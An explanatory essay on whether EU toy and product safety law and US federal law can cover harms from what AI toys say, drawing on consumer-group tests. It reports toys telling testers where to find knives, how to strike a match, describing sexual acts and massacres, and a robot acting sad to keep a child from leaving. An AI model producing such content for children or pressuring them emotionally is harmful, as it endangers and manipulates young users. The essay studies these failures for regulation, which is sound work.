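# Can toy and product safety law cover hazards that come from what an AI says?

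## How AI toys work and what they have said in tests

An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended spoken conversations using a generative language model, usually over the internet. The model, like the one behind ChatGPT, composes a new reply to whatever the user says. AI toys come as teddy bears, plastic rabbits, small robots and stuffed rockets. In November 2026 a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 of them on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499, many listed for children as young as three, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). That month the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, published tests of seven AI toys. One, a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs, listed ten places in a home where a researcher might find knives and gave step-by-step directions for striking a match.

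A child who followed the panda's directions could suffer a cut or a burn, yet no inspection of the toy's seams, stuffing or battery would find the cause. A dialogue hazard is a possible harm that arises from what an AI toy says and not from its materials, parts or electronics. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States wrote toy safety law for choking, poisoning, burns and other physical hazards. Whether that law can also cover dialogue hazards may well depend on the part in question: what counts as a risk, who checks a toy before sale, what happens when its software changes, how a product is recalled, and who pays for harm.

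### From a child's question to the toy's reply

Talking toys are older than generative models. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent a recording of the child's voice to company servers, where software picked the best match from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk*). Someone could have read all of those lines before the doll went on sale, but that kind of review isn't possible for an AI toy because it has no script.

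An AI toy works through a chain of five stages, starting at the microphone. The toy maker decides when the microphone is on, and makers have chosen differently. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a PIRG survey (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes one toy that records only while the child holds down a button, another that waits for a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking, and a third that listens without needing either.

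Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. The toy maker chooses this software too, whether it builds or buys it, and any errors carry into the later steps. The words "Hey Miko" activated Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, but its software sometimes transcribed them as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked the robot to dance, it described a dance move from the game. The same error occurred with the user's age set to five.

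Next, the maker's software adds text to the child's words before sending them to the model. In ToyTalk, a classroom system that Xiao and colleagues built so that children could give their own toys a voice, a child answers questions such as what the toy's job is. The system stores the answers as a character description, and the model composes each reply from that description and the conversation so far. A commercial maker can use the same stage to state the child's age, list forbidden topics and filter the question or the answer. These instructions and filters, together with the model's training, are the toy's guardrails, the measures meant to keep its replies suitable for children.

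The text then goes to the model, which usually belongs to another company. All three toys that PIRG managed to test in 2025 ran on commercially available models. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could choose a different model through a web page. Curio, which makes a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to the xAI model), named OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in its fine print, in a list of companies that might receive a child's information. Miko did not name a model on its robot's packaging or product page.

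The model supplier controls the training and sets the terms of use. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, but it also pointed to policies that let other companies build products on those models if they "keep minors safe". It offers these companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers have to use the tools. Access seems easy to get. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes and that the big AI companies asked toy developers for only an email address and a credit card.

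Finally, speech synthesis software reads the answer aloud in a voice that the maker or owner has chosen. Some of the Amazon listings advertised a toy that could copy a family member's voice.

No single company controls what the child hears. The toy maker designs the toy and writes the model's instructions, but a separate supplier trained the model, largely for adult users. A parent may set the child's age or, with Kumma, replace the model. Most models' replies are also partly random, and Murray and colleagues found that the same question could bring different answers. Any law that assigns responsibility for a toy's speech has to deal with this divided control.

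### What testers heard

Murray and colleagues bought four toys for PIRG's first tests of AI toys, in November 2025. They could not test one, a plastic robot, because it could not stay connected to the internet long enough. They asked the other three where to find dangerous household objects. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in exchanges lasting ten minutes to an hour.

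| | Kumma (no stated age range) | Miko 3 (ages 5–10) | Curio's Grok (ages 3–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find dangerous objects | Gave places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave places for matches and plastic bags | Gave a place for plastic bags |
| Adult topics, early in a talk | Some information, then a change of subject | Usually pointed to a grown-up | Often changed the subject |
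| Adult topics, longer talks | Explicit sexual content | Kept too little memory for a long talk to develop | Kept to its limits |

Kumma often gave a warning and the information together. When asked about knives, it told the researcher to get an adult's help but also said to look in the kitchen drawer or the knife block. When the researchers switched the toy to a model from the French company Mistral, it said that matches are for grown-ups while listing the steps for striking one. A small child may take in the steps and miss the warning.

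In the long conversations, when the bear was running on GPT-4o again, it discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and introduced themes that the researchers had not raised. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The Miko 3 robot probably did better partly because it carried little or nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations had few chances to drift.

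Miko 3 did worse when the researchers tried to leave. Once it showed a scared expression and shook from side to side. When asked how it would feel if the user went away, it said it would be very sad. The robot also rewarded daily play with "gems", and its screen sometimes suggested content that required a paid subscription.

A year later PIRG tested seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Alilo markets the bunny for children from age three. The bunny had also failed a PIRG test in 2025, and in December of that year the company said it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review".

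Kumma, by contrast, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Its maker had temporarily suspended sales after the 2025 findings. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Miko 3 protested less often when researchers ended a conversation, and that its owners could turn the chatbot off entirely. Guardrails can evidently improve within a year when a maker works on them, but the bunny's second failure suggests that a maker's assurance is poor evidence that it has done that work.

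NBC News published its own tests of AI toys in November 2026. The Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" from age three, drew the most attention. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, it described massacres and sexual violence from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries in graphic detail. Other toys in the same tests switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple".

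In a risk assessment published in January 2026, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, found that more than a quarter of AI toy replies were unsuitable for children, including content on drugs, sex and risky activities (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*).

These results are good evidence that toys on open sale can produce such replies, but much weaker evidence of how often children hear them. In PIRG's tests adults asked the questions, some of them persistently, and Murray and colleagues thought it unlikely that a child would put the sexual questions in the same way. Common Sense's figure of a quarter also depends on what its testers chose to ask. Samples of three or seven toys cover only a small share of the market, and each result holds only for the model and settings in use on the day of the test.

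None of these tests yields an injury rate either. For toys in general, Murray and colleagues put the American toll at 150,000 or more deaths and emergency-room injuries a year among children aged 14 and under. Nobody has a comparable number for harm from a toy's speech. That gap is weak evidence of safety, since a hospital that treats a burn has little reason to record what a toy said beforehand. Better test design could fix some of these weaknesses, but it could not supply the missing injury data.

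### How children talk to AI toys

Findings from adults who probe an AI toy for an hour would matter less if children only asked it for stories and songs. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how children use these toys.

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 with three Curio toys over two sessions in October 2025. In each session the children had 45 minutes to play and talk with the toys, note what they liked and disliked, and draw comics about what might happen next. They treated the toys as social beings and tried to work out what kind of companion each one was. The toys often misunderstood them or responded in ways that did not fit the game. When this happened, the children stayed interested and began to test and provoke the toys, moving into what the researchers call adversarial play.

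This weakens the objection that only an adult would push a toy toward its limits. Dangol and colleagues describe the behaviour as a normal part of childhood, when children test rules and reverse roles with each other and with robots. But the study included only eight children, who already knew the adult researchers and were used to such design sessions. Provoking a toy is also quite different from leading it step by step into a subject the child may know nothing about.

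Xiao and colleagues studied 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five elementary schools during a two-week, teacher-led workshop. The children mostly designed friendly, supportive characters for their toys and gave them rules for how to treat people. In conversation, they most often asked about the toy's identity and tested its knowledge, but they also explored its abilities, memory and relationships. When a reply was not what they expected, they corrected the toy, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. Instructors could insert factual errors into selected replies for the children to find, so the workshop was also a lesson in checking answers.

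Together, the studies suggest that real conversations include a lot of probing, much of it about facts. Neither study included a child under six, although sellers promote many AI toys for three-year-olds. This gap is serious because the youngest users are probably the least able to notice a wrong answer or heed a warning.

### Four kinds of dialogue hazard

The replies in these tests could do harm in four ways, and the law may cover some of them more easily than others.

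Advice leading to physical injury includes the panda's list of places to find knives and its instructions for lighting a match. Toy law has long dealt with the resulting harms, which are cuts, burns and poisonings. Unusually, though, the child causes the injury with another object after hearing the toy.

Any harm from sexual or violent content is psychological and comes from hearing it, so the child doesn't have to act on it to be harmed. Such content can be harmful even when it is accurate, and Pixie-Paw's descriptions were of real atrocities. The child's age matters a great deal, and a single toy may be intended for children as young as 3 and as old as 12.

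Emotional dependence or manipulation builds up over time. A regulator looking at a single remark, such as a robot telling a child it will miss them, might see no fault in it. The worry is about a child who hears such remarks repeatedly, or who gives up time with friends or presses a parent for a subscription because of the toy's replies. Murray and colleagues concede that it is too early for long-term studies of these effects.

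False information ranges from a misspelled "apple" to a wrong answer about whether a berry is safe to eat. Most errors will do little damage. But Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which children trusted AI-generated content too much, partly because a model's wrong answers seem as authoritative as its right ones.

The kinds overlap. As the berry example shows, a false answer can also be advice that leads to physical injury. Some complaints about AI toys fall outside all four kinds. Parents may object to a toy that discusses whether God exists, as all three toys did in PIRG's 2025 tests, but a cautious answer on religion is more a matter of family preference than of safety law. Privacy is also separate. PIRG found in 2026 that the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, took photographs unexpectedly even in a mode that its maker said would prevent this, which is a fault in what the toy records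 rather than in what it says.

### The three tools of product safety law

Product safety law can apply to a toy before it is sold, while it is on the market or in people's homes, and after someone has been harmed.

Before a toy is sold, its maker has to show that it meets the legal requirements. In the EU this procedure is called conformity assessment. A maker can often carry it out alone by following a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard. Once the Official Journal has cited the standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply. In other cases a notified body, an independent organisation with EU authorisation to do such work, has to assess the toy. American federal law makes a privately written standard, ASTM F963, mandatory for toys, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the agency responsible. These checks work well for properties that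 stay the same. A laboratory can pull at a bear's button eye or measure the lead in its paint, and the result should hold for every bear made the same way. It is less clear how a laboratory should test a bear that may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Unsafe toys also reach buyers despite the rules, and Murray and colleagues warn shoppers not to assume that everything on sale has been tested.

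Surveillance and recall deal with unsafe products that have already reached the market. In the EU, market surveillance authorities check goods on sale and can order a withdrawal, which stops further sales, or a recall, which also seeks to get back, repair or neutralise products that consumers already own. The CPSC issues notices when it finds that a company has broken a mandatory standard, and it issued 498 for toys in the first half of 2025. Virtually all American recalls are voluntary, according to Murray and colleagues, because the agency has no automatic power to order one. Surveillance depends on someone noticing the fault. An inspector at a port can find lead in a shipment of toys before a child falls ill, but a harmful reply may come only after half an hour of talk in a child's bedroom, and the only record may be on a company's server.

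After a child is injured, the family can seek compensation from the maker or another company in the supply chain. In the EU, the main law for such claims is the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must implement in national law. In the United States, these claims rest largely on state law. The claimant generally has to show that the product was defective, that the child suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, and that the defect caused it. With an AI toy, the family would have to link the injury to particular words, which the toy may never repeat, and then work out whether the fault lay with the toy maker's instructions or the supplier's model. The risk of having to pay compensation also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, even where no specific safety rule applies.

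## Whether harmful speech counts as a safety risk in EU law

The EU's safety requirements for toys do not mention what a toy says. To act against an AI toy because of its replies, an authority would have to rely on general words such as "risk" and "health". It would need to show that the product is legally a toy, that its speech presents a risk, and that this risk breaches a requirement.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Toy Safety Directive, applies to toys that reach the market until 1 August 2030. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Toy Safety Regulation (TSR), applies to toys that reach the market after that. The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) fills gaps in the toy laws.

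The TSR has been in force since 1 January 2026, but only a few parts apply so far, such as the rules on notified bodies and penalties. Shops may keep selling toys after 1 August 2030 if the toys complied with the Directive and first reached the EU market before that date. A shop that receives a toy bear from an importer in July 2030 could therefore sell it that December even if it never met the TSR's safety requirements. But from August 2030, authorities will use the TSR's enforcement procedures against these older toys too.

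In the meantime, the Commission can amend parts of the Directive. The latest change listed on its page *The Toy Safety Directive 2009/48/EC* is from January 2026 and concerns cobalt.

### Which talking products are toys

Both toy laws cover products "designed or intended" for children under 14 to play with, even if play is not their only purpose, so a toy robot that also teaches spelling is still covered. A maker cannot avoid these laws by leaving an age off the box. Under the TSR, a product is for play if a parent could reasonably assume so from its functions, dimensions and characteristics, and the Directive has a similar test for a toy's age group. Kumma had no stated age range, but most parents would consider a talking teddy bear a toy.

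Interactive software for leisure and entertainment, such as a computer game, is not a toy under either law. Desara Dushi points out in MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* that the TSR therefore covers a teddy bear with a built-in AI system but not a children's chatbot on a phone. The TSR also excludes reading and educational books for children over three, unless they have play value.

These exclusions apply to certain types of product, and they do not exclude any type of hazard when the product is a toy. This weakens an argument that a manufacturer might base on them, that lawmakers did not want toy inspectors to judge stories and games.

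The Commission will be able to settle borderline cases by deciding whether a kind of product counts as a toy. Dushi says this power starts in June 2027, but Article 59 of the TSR does not include that date, so the power seems to start in August 2030 with most of the other rules.

Neither toy law directly addresses whether a toy includes a language model that runs on another company's server. This may not matter much in practice, because the child hears the reply from the toy, and conversation is one of the toy's functions. Under both laws, the manufacturer is whoever makes a toy, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name. A toy maker that uses another company's model therefore remains responsible for the safety of the whole toy. The model's supplier would normally have no duties under toy law unless it also sold toys.

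### What the Toy Safety Directive covers

Article 10 of the Directive sets a general safety requirement that toys "shall not jeopardise the safety or health of users or third parties" when children use them "as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind the behaviour of children". Annex II sets particular requirements for physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electrical properties, hygiene and radioactivity.

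Nothing in Annex II covers what a toy says. The closest item is a limit on noise, which protects children's hearing. An authority could use it against a toy that talks too loudly, regardless of what the toy says.

The general requirement applies even when a toy meets every item in Annex II. Some evidence of this is in recital 80 of the TSR, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law that explain the reasons for it. According to the recital, some toys under the Directive met the particular requirements but still posed a risk to children, so they failed the general requirement.

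A toy's speech can breach the general requirement only if it can cause harm. The Directive defines harm as "physical injury or any other damage to health, including long-term health effects". A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probable rate at which a hazard causes harm with the severity of that harm. These definitions do not mention a toy's materials or parts.

Advice that leads to physical injury fits the Directive's definitions fairly well. If a child is burned while following the GoLabs panda's directions for striking a match, the burn is a physical injury. The manufacturer could object that the match burned the child and that an adult had left it within reach, but a hazard only has to be a potential source of harm, and the Directive does not require the toy itself to touch the child.

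Manufacturers already have to supply instructions and safety information with their toys. If a leaflet in the box taught a four-year-old to strike a match, an authority would almost certainly consider the leaflet relevant to safety. There seems to be no good reason to treat the same words differently when they come from a loudspeaker.

Foreseeable use also covers more than polite questions. In the play sessions that Dangol and colleagues observed, children began to provoke their toys when the toys misunderstood them, and a manufacturer could hardly call this unexpected. The Directive also takes account of the intended age group's abilities, so a warning before dangerous instructions would do little to make them safe for a three-year-old. An adult spending an hour trying to get sexual content from a toy is weaker evidence of foreseeable use.

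It is more doubtful that the Directive covers psychological harm. The phrase "any other damage to health" is broad enough to include severe anxiety, and the Directive has no definition of health that would exclude it. But lawmakers may have had only illnesses in mind, such as those caused by a toy's chemicals. This narrower reading gets some support from the Commission's 2023 proposal to protect children's mental health through toy law. Ashton (2023), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reported that the proposal "extends the definition of health", which would be an odd description if the existing law already covered mental health. Still, a 2023 proposal does not determine what a 2009 law means, and lawmakers sometimes spell out a protection that already exists.

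Even where the general requirement applies, a manufacturer might not look for harmful speech. Article 18 of the Directive requires manufacturers to analyse a toy's "chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards" before sale. A manufacturer could plausibly complete that analysis without testing what its bear says. The bear would still have to be safe, but an authority might be the first to check its speech.

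One harmful reply would not be enough to prove a risk, because the definition of risk includes probability. An authority would have to estimate how often a child would hear such a reply, using repeated tests and what it knows about how children play. The Directive requires authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which lets them act before the science is certain. This makes the lack of injury figures less of an obstacle, though authorities would still need some evidence of a risk.

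### How the mental-health wording changed

The TSR could have ended the doubt about psychological harm. In February 2022, the European Parliament called on the Commission to make sure EU law addressed the risks of internet-connected toys. The European Commission's proposal for a toy safety regulation (2023) mentions this request, but its explanatory memorandum is mainly about harmful chemicals and the number of unsafe toys on sale.

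The European Commission's draft toy safety regulation would have changed the general safety requirement to cover foreseeable risks to the "psychological and mental health, well-being and cognitive development of children", according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *European Commission publishes its proposed new toy safety regulation* (2023). The reason, according to a draft recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)462*, was that digital technologies may pose risks to children "which go beyond their physical health".

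Under this draft, an authority dealing with the Pixie-Paw cat's descriptions of massacres would not have needed to argue that health includes mental health, but it would still have had to show that the descriptions posed a risk. The Commission proposed no specific requirements for AI. The European Parliament's summary *Safety of toys and repealing Directive 2009/48/EC* notes that the categories in Annex II stayed the same.

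The trade association Toy Industries of Europe objected in its *Proposal for a new Toy Safety Regulation* (2023) that assessments of mental health and well-being "will always be too subjective". It feared that officials could use the wording against toy swords or rainbow-coloured teddy bears. It added that authorities in 27 member states might judge the same toy differently, and that manufacturers had no harmonised standard to follow.

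The worry about standards is reasonable because laboratories have no settled way to measure harm to a child's well-being. The association's examples are a less convincing objection to controls on dialogue. Parents disagree about toy swords, but very few would want a toy for three-year-olds to describe sexual acts. A narrower rule could have covered such speech without requiring officials to judge matters like a toy bear's colour.

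The final TSR did not keep the proposed wording. A summary of the MEPs' position by the news site EUbusiness already has a weaker version, in which the safety assessment would consider health risks "and when appropriate mental health". In the final TSR, the general requirement in Article 5(2) refers only to "a risk to the safety or health of users or other persons". Mental health appears instead in recital 16, under which a manufacturer's safety assessment should take into account the health risk from digitally connected toys, "where appropriate, including any risk posed to mental health". Neither provision includes the proposed references to children's well-being and cognitive development.

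This is close to what the trade association wanted, but the similarity does not prove that lobbying caused the change. Lawmakers may also have wanted the TSR to match the GPSR, which they had adopted in May 2023. Recital 23 of the GPSR contains nearly the same passage about connected products and mental health, but without "where appropriate".

The association also got roughly the delay it wanted. The Commission's draft allowed 30 months for the changeover, the industry asked for more than 54, and the final dates allow 55.

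### What the TSR's articles and recitals do

The move from an article to a recital matters because only articles create duties. Recitals help courts interpret unclear articles but cannot override them. An authority therefore could not penalise a manufacturer for breaching recital 16. It would have to argue that "health" in Article 5(2) includes mental health, citing the recital as support.

Recital 16 is good support for the view that the TSR covers mental health, because it treats risks to mental health as health risks. A manufacturer could reply that lawmakers removed explicit words about mental health from the binding requirement, and a court might accept this. But recital 16 would have little purpose if the TSR did not cover mental health at all, so it seems more likely that lawmakers wanted a vaguer duty rather than none.

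The phrase "where appropriate" gives manufacturers some discretion. The maker of a remote-controlled car with a phone app could reasonably decide that the car poses no risk to mental health. The same decision would be much harder to defend for a toy whose main function is open-ended conversation with young children.

Some summaries make the duty sound firmer than it is. For example, Product Compliance Institute's *New EU Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 published* (2025) states that safety assessments for connected toys "must also address risks to mental health". The European Parliament's summary, *Safety of toys and repealing Directive 2009/48/EC* (2025), keeps the words "should" and "where appropriate", but places the sentence on mental health directly after the binding rules on safety assessments without mentioning that it comes from a recital. A manufacturer relying on either summary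 could easily mistake the recital, which is a guide to interpretation, for a separate legal duty.

Dushi takes almost the opposite view in the MediaLaws essay, arguing that the TSR adds less than it first appears to because it mostly refers manufacturers to other laws for rules on AI, cybersecurity and personal data. Mental health and safety by design appear only in recitals, and the TSR contains no method for assessing mental health and no safety requirement specific to AI. In Dushi's view, lawmakers chose to state aspirations rather than impose obligations in the area where children's vulnerabilities are newest and least understood.

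Recital 14 of the EU's Toy Safety Regulation states that the regulation should not set particular safety requirements for hazards that come from putting AI into toys, because those toys have to comply with the AI Act. Annex II of the Toy Safety Regulation therefore doesn't specify how often an AI teddy bear may give a dangerous answer, or which subjects it must refuse to discuss.

But recital 14 rules out only particular requirements. According to recital 13, lawmakers kept the general requirement because toys may present hazards that no particular requirement covers. Article 48, which is binding, supports this reading by empowering the Commission, under certain conditions, to act against a toy that presents a risk even though it meets all the particular requirements. The lack of an AI rule in Annex II therefore does not exclude an AI toy's speech from the TSR.

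Dushi's essay also overlooks Article 25, which makes two changes to the safety assessment. The first requires manufacturers to analyse "the hazards that the toy may present". The words "in particular" before the familiar list of chemical, physical and other hazards show that the list is not complete. The Directive's list lacks those words, so the change will make it harder for a manufacturer to leave speech out of its analysis.

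The other change, in Article 25(2)(c), applies to toys that fall under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act or the Radio Equipment Directive. Their manufacturers must take account of children's "particular vulnerabilities" when they assess and deal with hazards. The provision is easy to miss because it identifies these laws only by number. A toy that connects to the internet by Wi-Fi will normally fall under at least one of them, however the AI Act classifies it.

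This provision covers children's vulnerabilities only when they use such toys "as intended", whereas the general requirement also covers foreseeable use. A manufacturer might claim that a child who deliberately prompts a toy to give a bad answer is not using it as intended. The toy would still have to meet the general requirement, which takes children's behaviour into account.

The TSR defines hazard and risk in terms of harm but, unlike the Directive, does not define harm. An authority could argue that the word therefore has its ordinary meaning, which includes psychological harm. A manufacturer could point out that the TSR drops the Directive's phrase "any other damage to health", which supported that reading. The missing definition probably makes little difference, because Article 5(2) still refers to health, but it leaves more for a court to decide.

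These provisions make the TSR a modest improvement on the Directive for dialogue hazards. They strengthen the case that a manufacturer must consider speech hazards before sale, but give little guidance on what would be enough.

### How the GPSR fills the gaps

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), has applied since December 2024 and covers most consumer products. Where a product has its own safety law, as toys do, the GPSR applies only to "risks or categories of risks which are not covered" by that law's requirements.

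This rule weakens a manufacturer's most obvious defence, that the Toy Safety Directive protects only physical health. If a court agreed, the GPSR's general safety requirement could apply to psychological harm, because the Directive would not cover it. If the court decided that the Directive does protect mental health, the manufacturer would have to meet the Directive's own general requirement. The manufacturer might still argue that the AI Act covers the risk and so displaces the GPSR, but this would depend on which of the AI Act's rules apply to the toy.

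Under the GPSR's general requirement, companies may sell only safe products. A safe product presents no risk, or only "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", at a level consistent with strong protection of consumers' health and safety. This suits a language model better than the TSR's wording. Read literally, the TSR's rule that toys "shall not present a risk" would ban any toy with even a tiny chance of giving a harmful answer, and no manufacturer can rule out such an answer from a model whose replies are partly random. Authorities are unlikely to apply the rule so strictly, but the GPSR explicitly allows some small risks.

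The GPSR defines risk much as the toy laws do, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its category of serious risk, which calls for rapid intervention by authorities, includes risks whose effects "are not immediate". This could matter for emotional dependence, which may take months to develop.

Article 6 of the GPSR lists what an authority should consider when it assesses a product, including the risk to vulnerable consumers such as children and, where relevant, the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The list also includes the effect of "non-embedded items" that determine, change or complete the way a product works. A language model on a remote server seems to fit this description well. The model's supplier might argue that it sells only a service, which the GPSR does not cover. But the authority would be assessing the toy, and it could count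 the model's effect on the toy without treating the model as a separate product.

The GPSR's recitals address mental health more directly than the TSR's. Recital 19 cites the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete "physical, mental and social well-being". Under recital 23, a safety assessment should take into account the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially that of children. Recitals guide the meaning of "health" in the articles but do not create a separate duty. A court would also probably not apply the WHO definition literally, because it is so broad that even mild disappointment with a toy could count as a reduction in well-being.

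The GPSR is weaker as a check before sale. It normally requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis, but not for products such as toys that have their own harmonised EU law. If only the GPSR covered a psychological risk, a toy maker would still have to sell a safe toy, but the GPSR would not require it to document how it had looked for the risk. Other parts of the GPSR, including its recall rules, do apply to toys.

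Under Article 6(2), an authority also could not call a toy dangerous just because less risky toys exist. In PIRG's 2025 tests, Curio's Grok kept to its limits in long conversations while Kumma did not. This shows that better guardrails were possible, but an authority would still have to establish that Kumma's replies posed an unacceptable risk.

### The four kinds of dialogue hazard under each law

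The table gives the most likely result for each kind of dialogue hazard, based on a reading of the legal texts and not on court rulings. The GPSR column applies only where the toy laws leave a gap.

| Dialogue hazard | Toy Safety Directive (until August 2030) | TSR (from August 2030) | GPSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice leading to physical injury | Probably covered by the general requirement | Probably covered, and the manufacturer has to assess it before sale | Covered if toy law leaves a gap |
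| Sexual or violent content | Uncertain, because "health" may mean only physical health | Arguably covered, with support from recital 16 | Probably covered if there is evidence of a risk to mental health |
| Emotional dependence or manipulation | Doubtful | Arguably covered if it damages mental health | Arguably covered, even if the damage is delayed |
| False information | Covered only if it could damage health | Covered only if it could damage health | Covered only if it could damage health |

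Advice that leads to physical injury is the strongest case because an authority does not need to win an argument about mental health. It could act under the Directive without waiting until 2030. The main dispute would be whether a child was likely enough to ask the question and follow the answer.

An authority would have to show that sexual or violent content poses a risk to health. A reply can be unsuitable for children, as many were in Common Sense Media's tests, without posing such a risk. A graphic account of sexual violence, told to a three-year-old by a toy the child trusts, is a much stronger case than a rude joke, which probably poses no risk to health. The authority would probably need evidence from child psychologists about how severe the effect could be, and the child's age would matter a great deal.

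Emotional dependence is harder to prove. With a robot such as Miko 3, an authority would need to know how often it protested when a child wanted to leave, and what this did to children over time. No studies of this exist yet. The precautionary principle and the Directive's reference to long-term health effects help a little, but neither can replace evidence that the toy harms children's health. The 2023 draft would have made this easier by covering well-being, which a child who gives up friends for a toy may lose without becoming ill. Pressure to buy a subscription mainly causes financial loss, so it belongs to consumer protection law, which the GPSR leaves in place.

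Whether false information counts as a safety risk depends almost entirely on its consequences. The law should treat a wrong answer about a poisonous berry like other advice that could lead to physical injury. Most other errors, such as misspelling a word, fall outside all three laws. The Commission's draft protected cognitive development, so it might have covered a toy that persistently taught children falsehoods, but the final TSR has no such wording.

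## Whether harmful speech counts as a safety risk in US federal law

US federal law protects people from "injury", which the CPSC, the agency responsible for toy safety, takes to mean physical injury. A toy that talks a child into doing something that causes a burn may therefore fall under federal safety law, but a toy that frightens a child or encourages emotional dependence probably does not. EU toy law protects children's "health", which leaves room to argue that it covers psychological harm.

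The CPSC would have to rely mainly on two statutes. The Consumer Product Safety Act gives it general powers over consumer products, and the Federal Hazardous Substances Act lets it ban toys that present certain hazards.

### How the Consumer Product Safety Act defines a hazard

The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) applies to any "consumer product", meaning an article, or a component of one, that companies make or distribute for people to use at home, at school or in recreation. A teddy bear with a chatbot, such as Kumma, is plainly a consumer product. If it is mainly for children aged 12 or younger, it is also a "children's product" and has to meet extra testing requirements. The Consumer Product Safety Commission considers the maker's age label, if it is reasonable, along with the advertising and whether shoppers commonly recognise the product as meant for children of that age. Kumma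 would probably be a children's product even though its maker gave no age range.

The language model is harder to classify. A court might not accept that software on another company's server is an "article" or a "component part" of a toy bear. This matters mainly for the model's supplier, which has a manufacturer's duties under the Act only if it makes or imports a consumer product. The CPSC could still assess the bear, including its spoken replies. For a children's chatbot that exists only as a phone app, the CPSC would first have to establish that software can be a consumer product.

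The Act defines "risk of injury" as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". The definition has no equivalent of the EU Directive's "any other damage to health", but it also does not include the word "physical".

The CPSC must find a "substantial product hazard" before it can order a company to repair, replace or refund a toy. A toy presents one if it breaks a safety rule in a way that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. It also presents one if it has a defect that creates such a risk because of the pattern of the defect, the number of toys sold, the severity of the risk or some other factor. No federal rule limits what a toy may say, so a case about dialogue would have to rest on a defect.

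### A toy explains how to light a match

If an AI toy like the GoLabs panda told a six-year-old how to strike a match, and the child got burned following the directions, the burn would be a personal injury on any reading of the Act. The CPSC would then need to show that the toy has a defect.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule on defects, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 1115.4*, supports counting harmful speech as a safety risk. Under the rule, a product made exactly as designed may still have a design defect if the risk of injury comes from "the operation or use of the product" or from its failure to operate as intended. An AI toy operates by talking, so a risk from what it says could come from its operation. If the maker wrote guardrails that should have blocked a harmful answer, the toy also failed to operate as intended.

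The rule also lists defects in a product's instructions, but it refers to instructions for assembling or using the product itself. A stuffed panda's directions for striking a match don't fit that description, so the CPSC would do better to rely on a defect in the toy's operation.

The agency would also have to show that the risk is substantial. As in the EU, one dangerous answer would not be enough, and the agency would have to estimate from repeated tests how often the toy gives usable directions. But every panda of the same model probably uses the same instructions and language model. A weakness in either would affect all of them, so even a rare dangerous answer could reach many children.

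Section 15 of the Act, which defines a substantial product hazard, requires a defect that "creates" a substantial risk. The product itself does not have to burn anyone, which weakens the objection a maker could raise here, as in the EU, that the match burned the child and not the toy. The Act also aims to protect the public from unreasonable risks of injury "associated with" consumer products, which is looser than "caused by". Congress also found that consumers often cannot anticipate risks because their abilities differ, and this is certainly true of a six-year-old with a match.

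The CPSC's acting chairman takes a narrower view. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Feldman (2026) told toy makers that the agency has no authority to evaluate physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.

It is unclear whether this wording excludes the burned child's injury. The burn could count if "physical" describes only the toy's characteristics, because talking is part of the toy's operation. If "physical" also describes the operation, the CPSC would look only at things like movement and heat. Feldman's statement that the agency is "not a content regulator" favours the narrower reading, but in the same speech he said the agency has clear authority over unreasonable risks of physical injury from toys that incorporate AI.

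The text of section 15 better supports the broader reading, because its definition of a substantial product hazard does not mention proximate cause. The CPSC could reasonably bring a case over the burned child, but a commission that shares Feldman's view might never do so.

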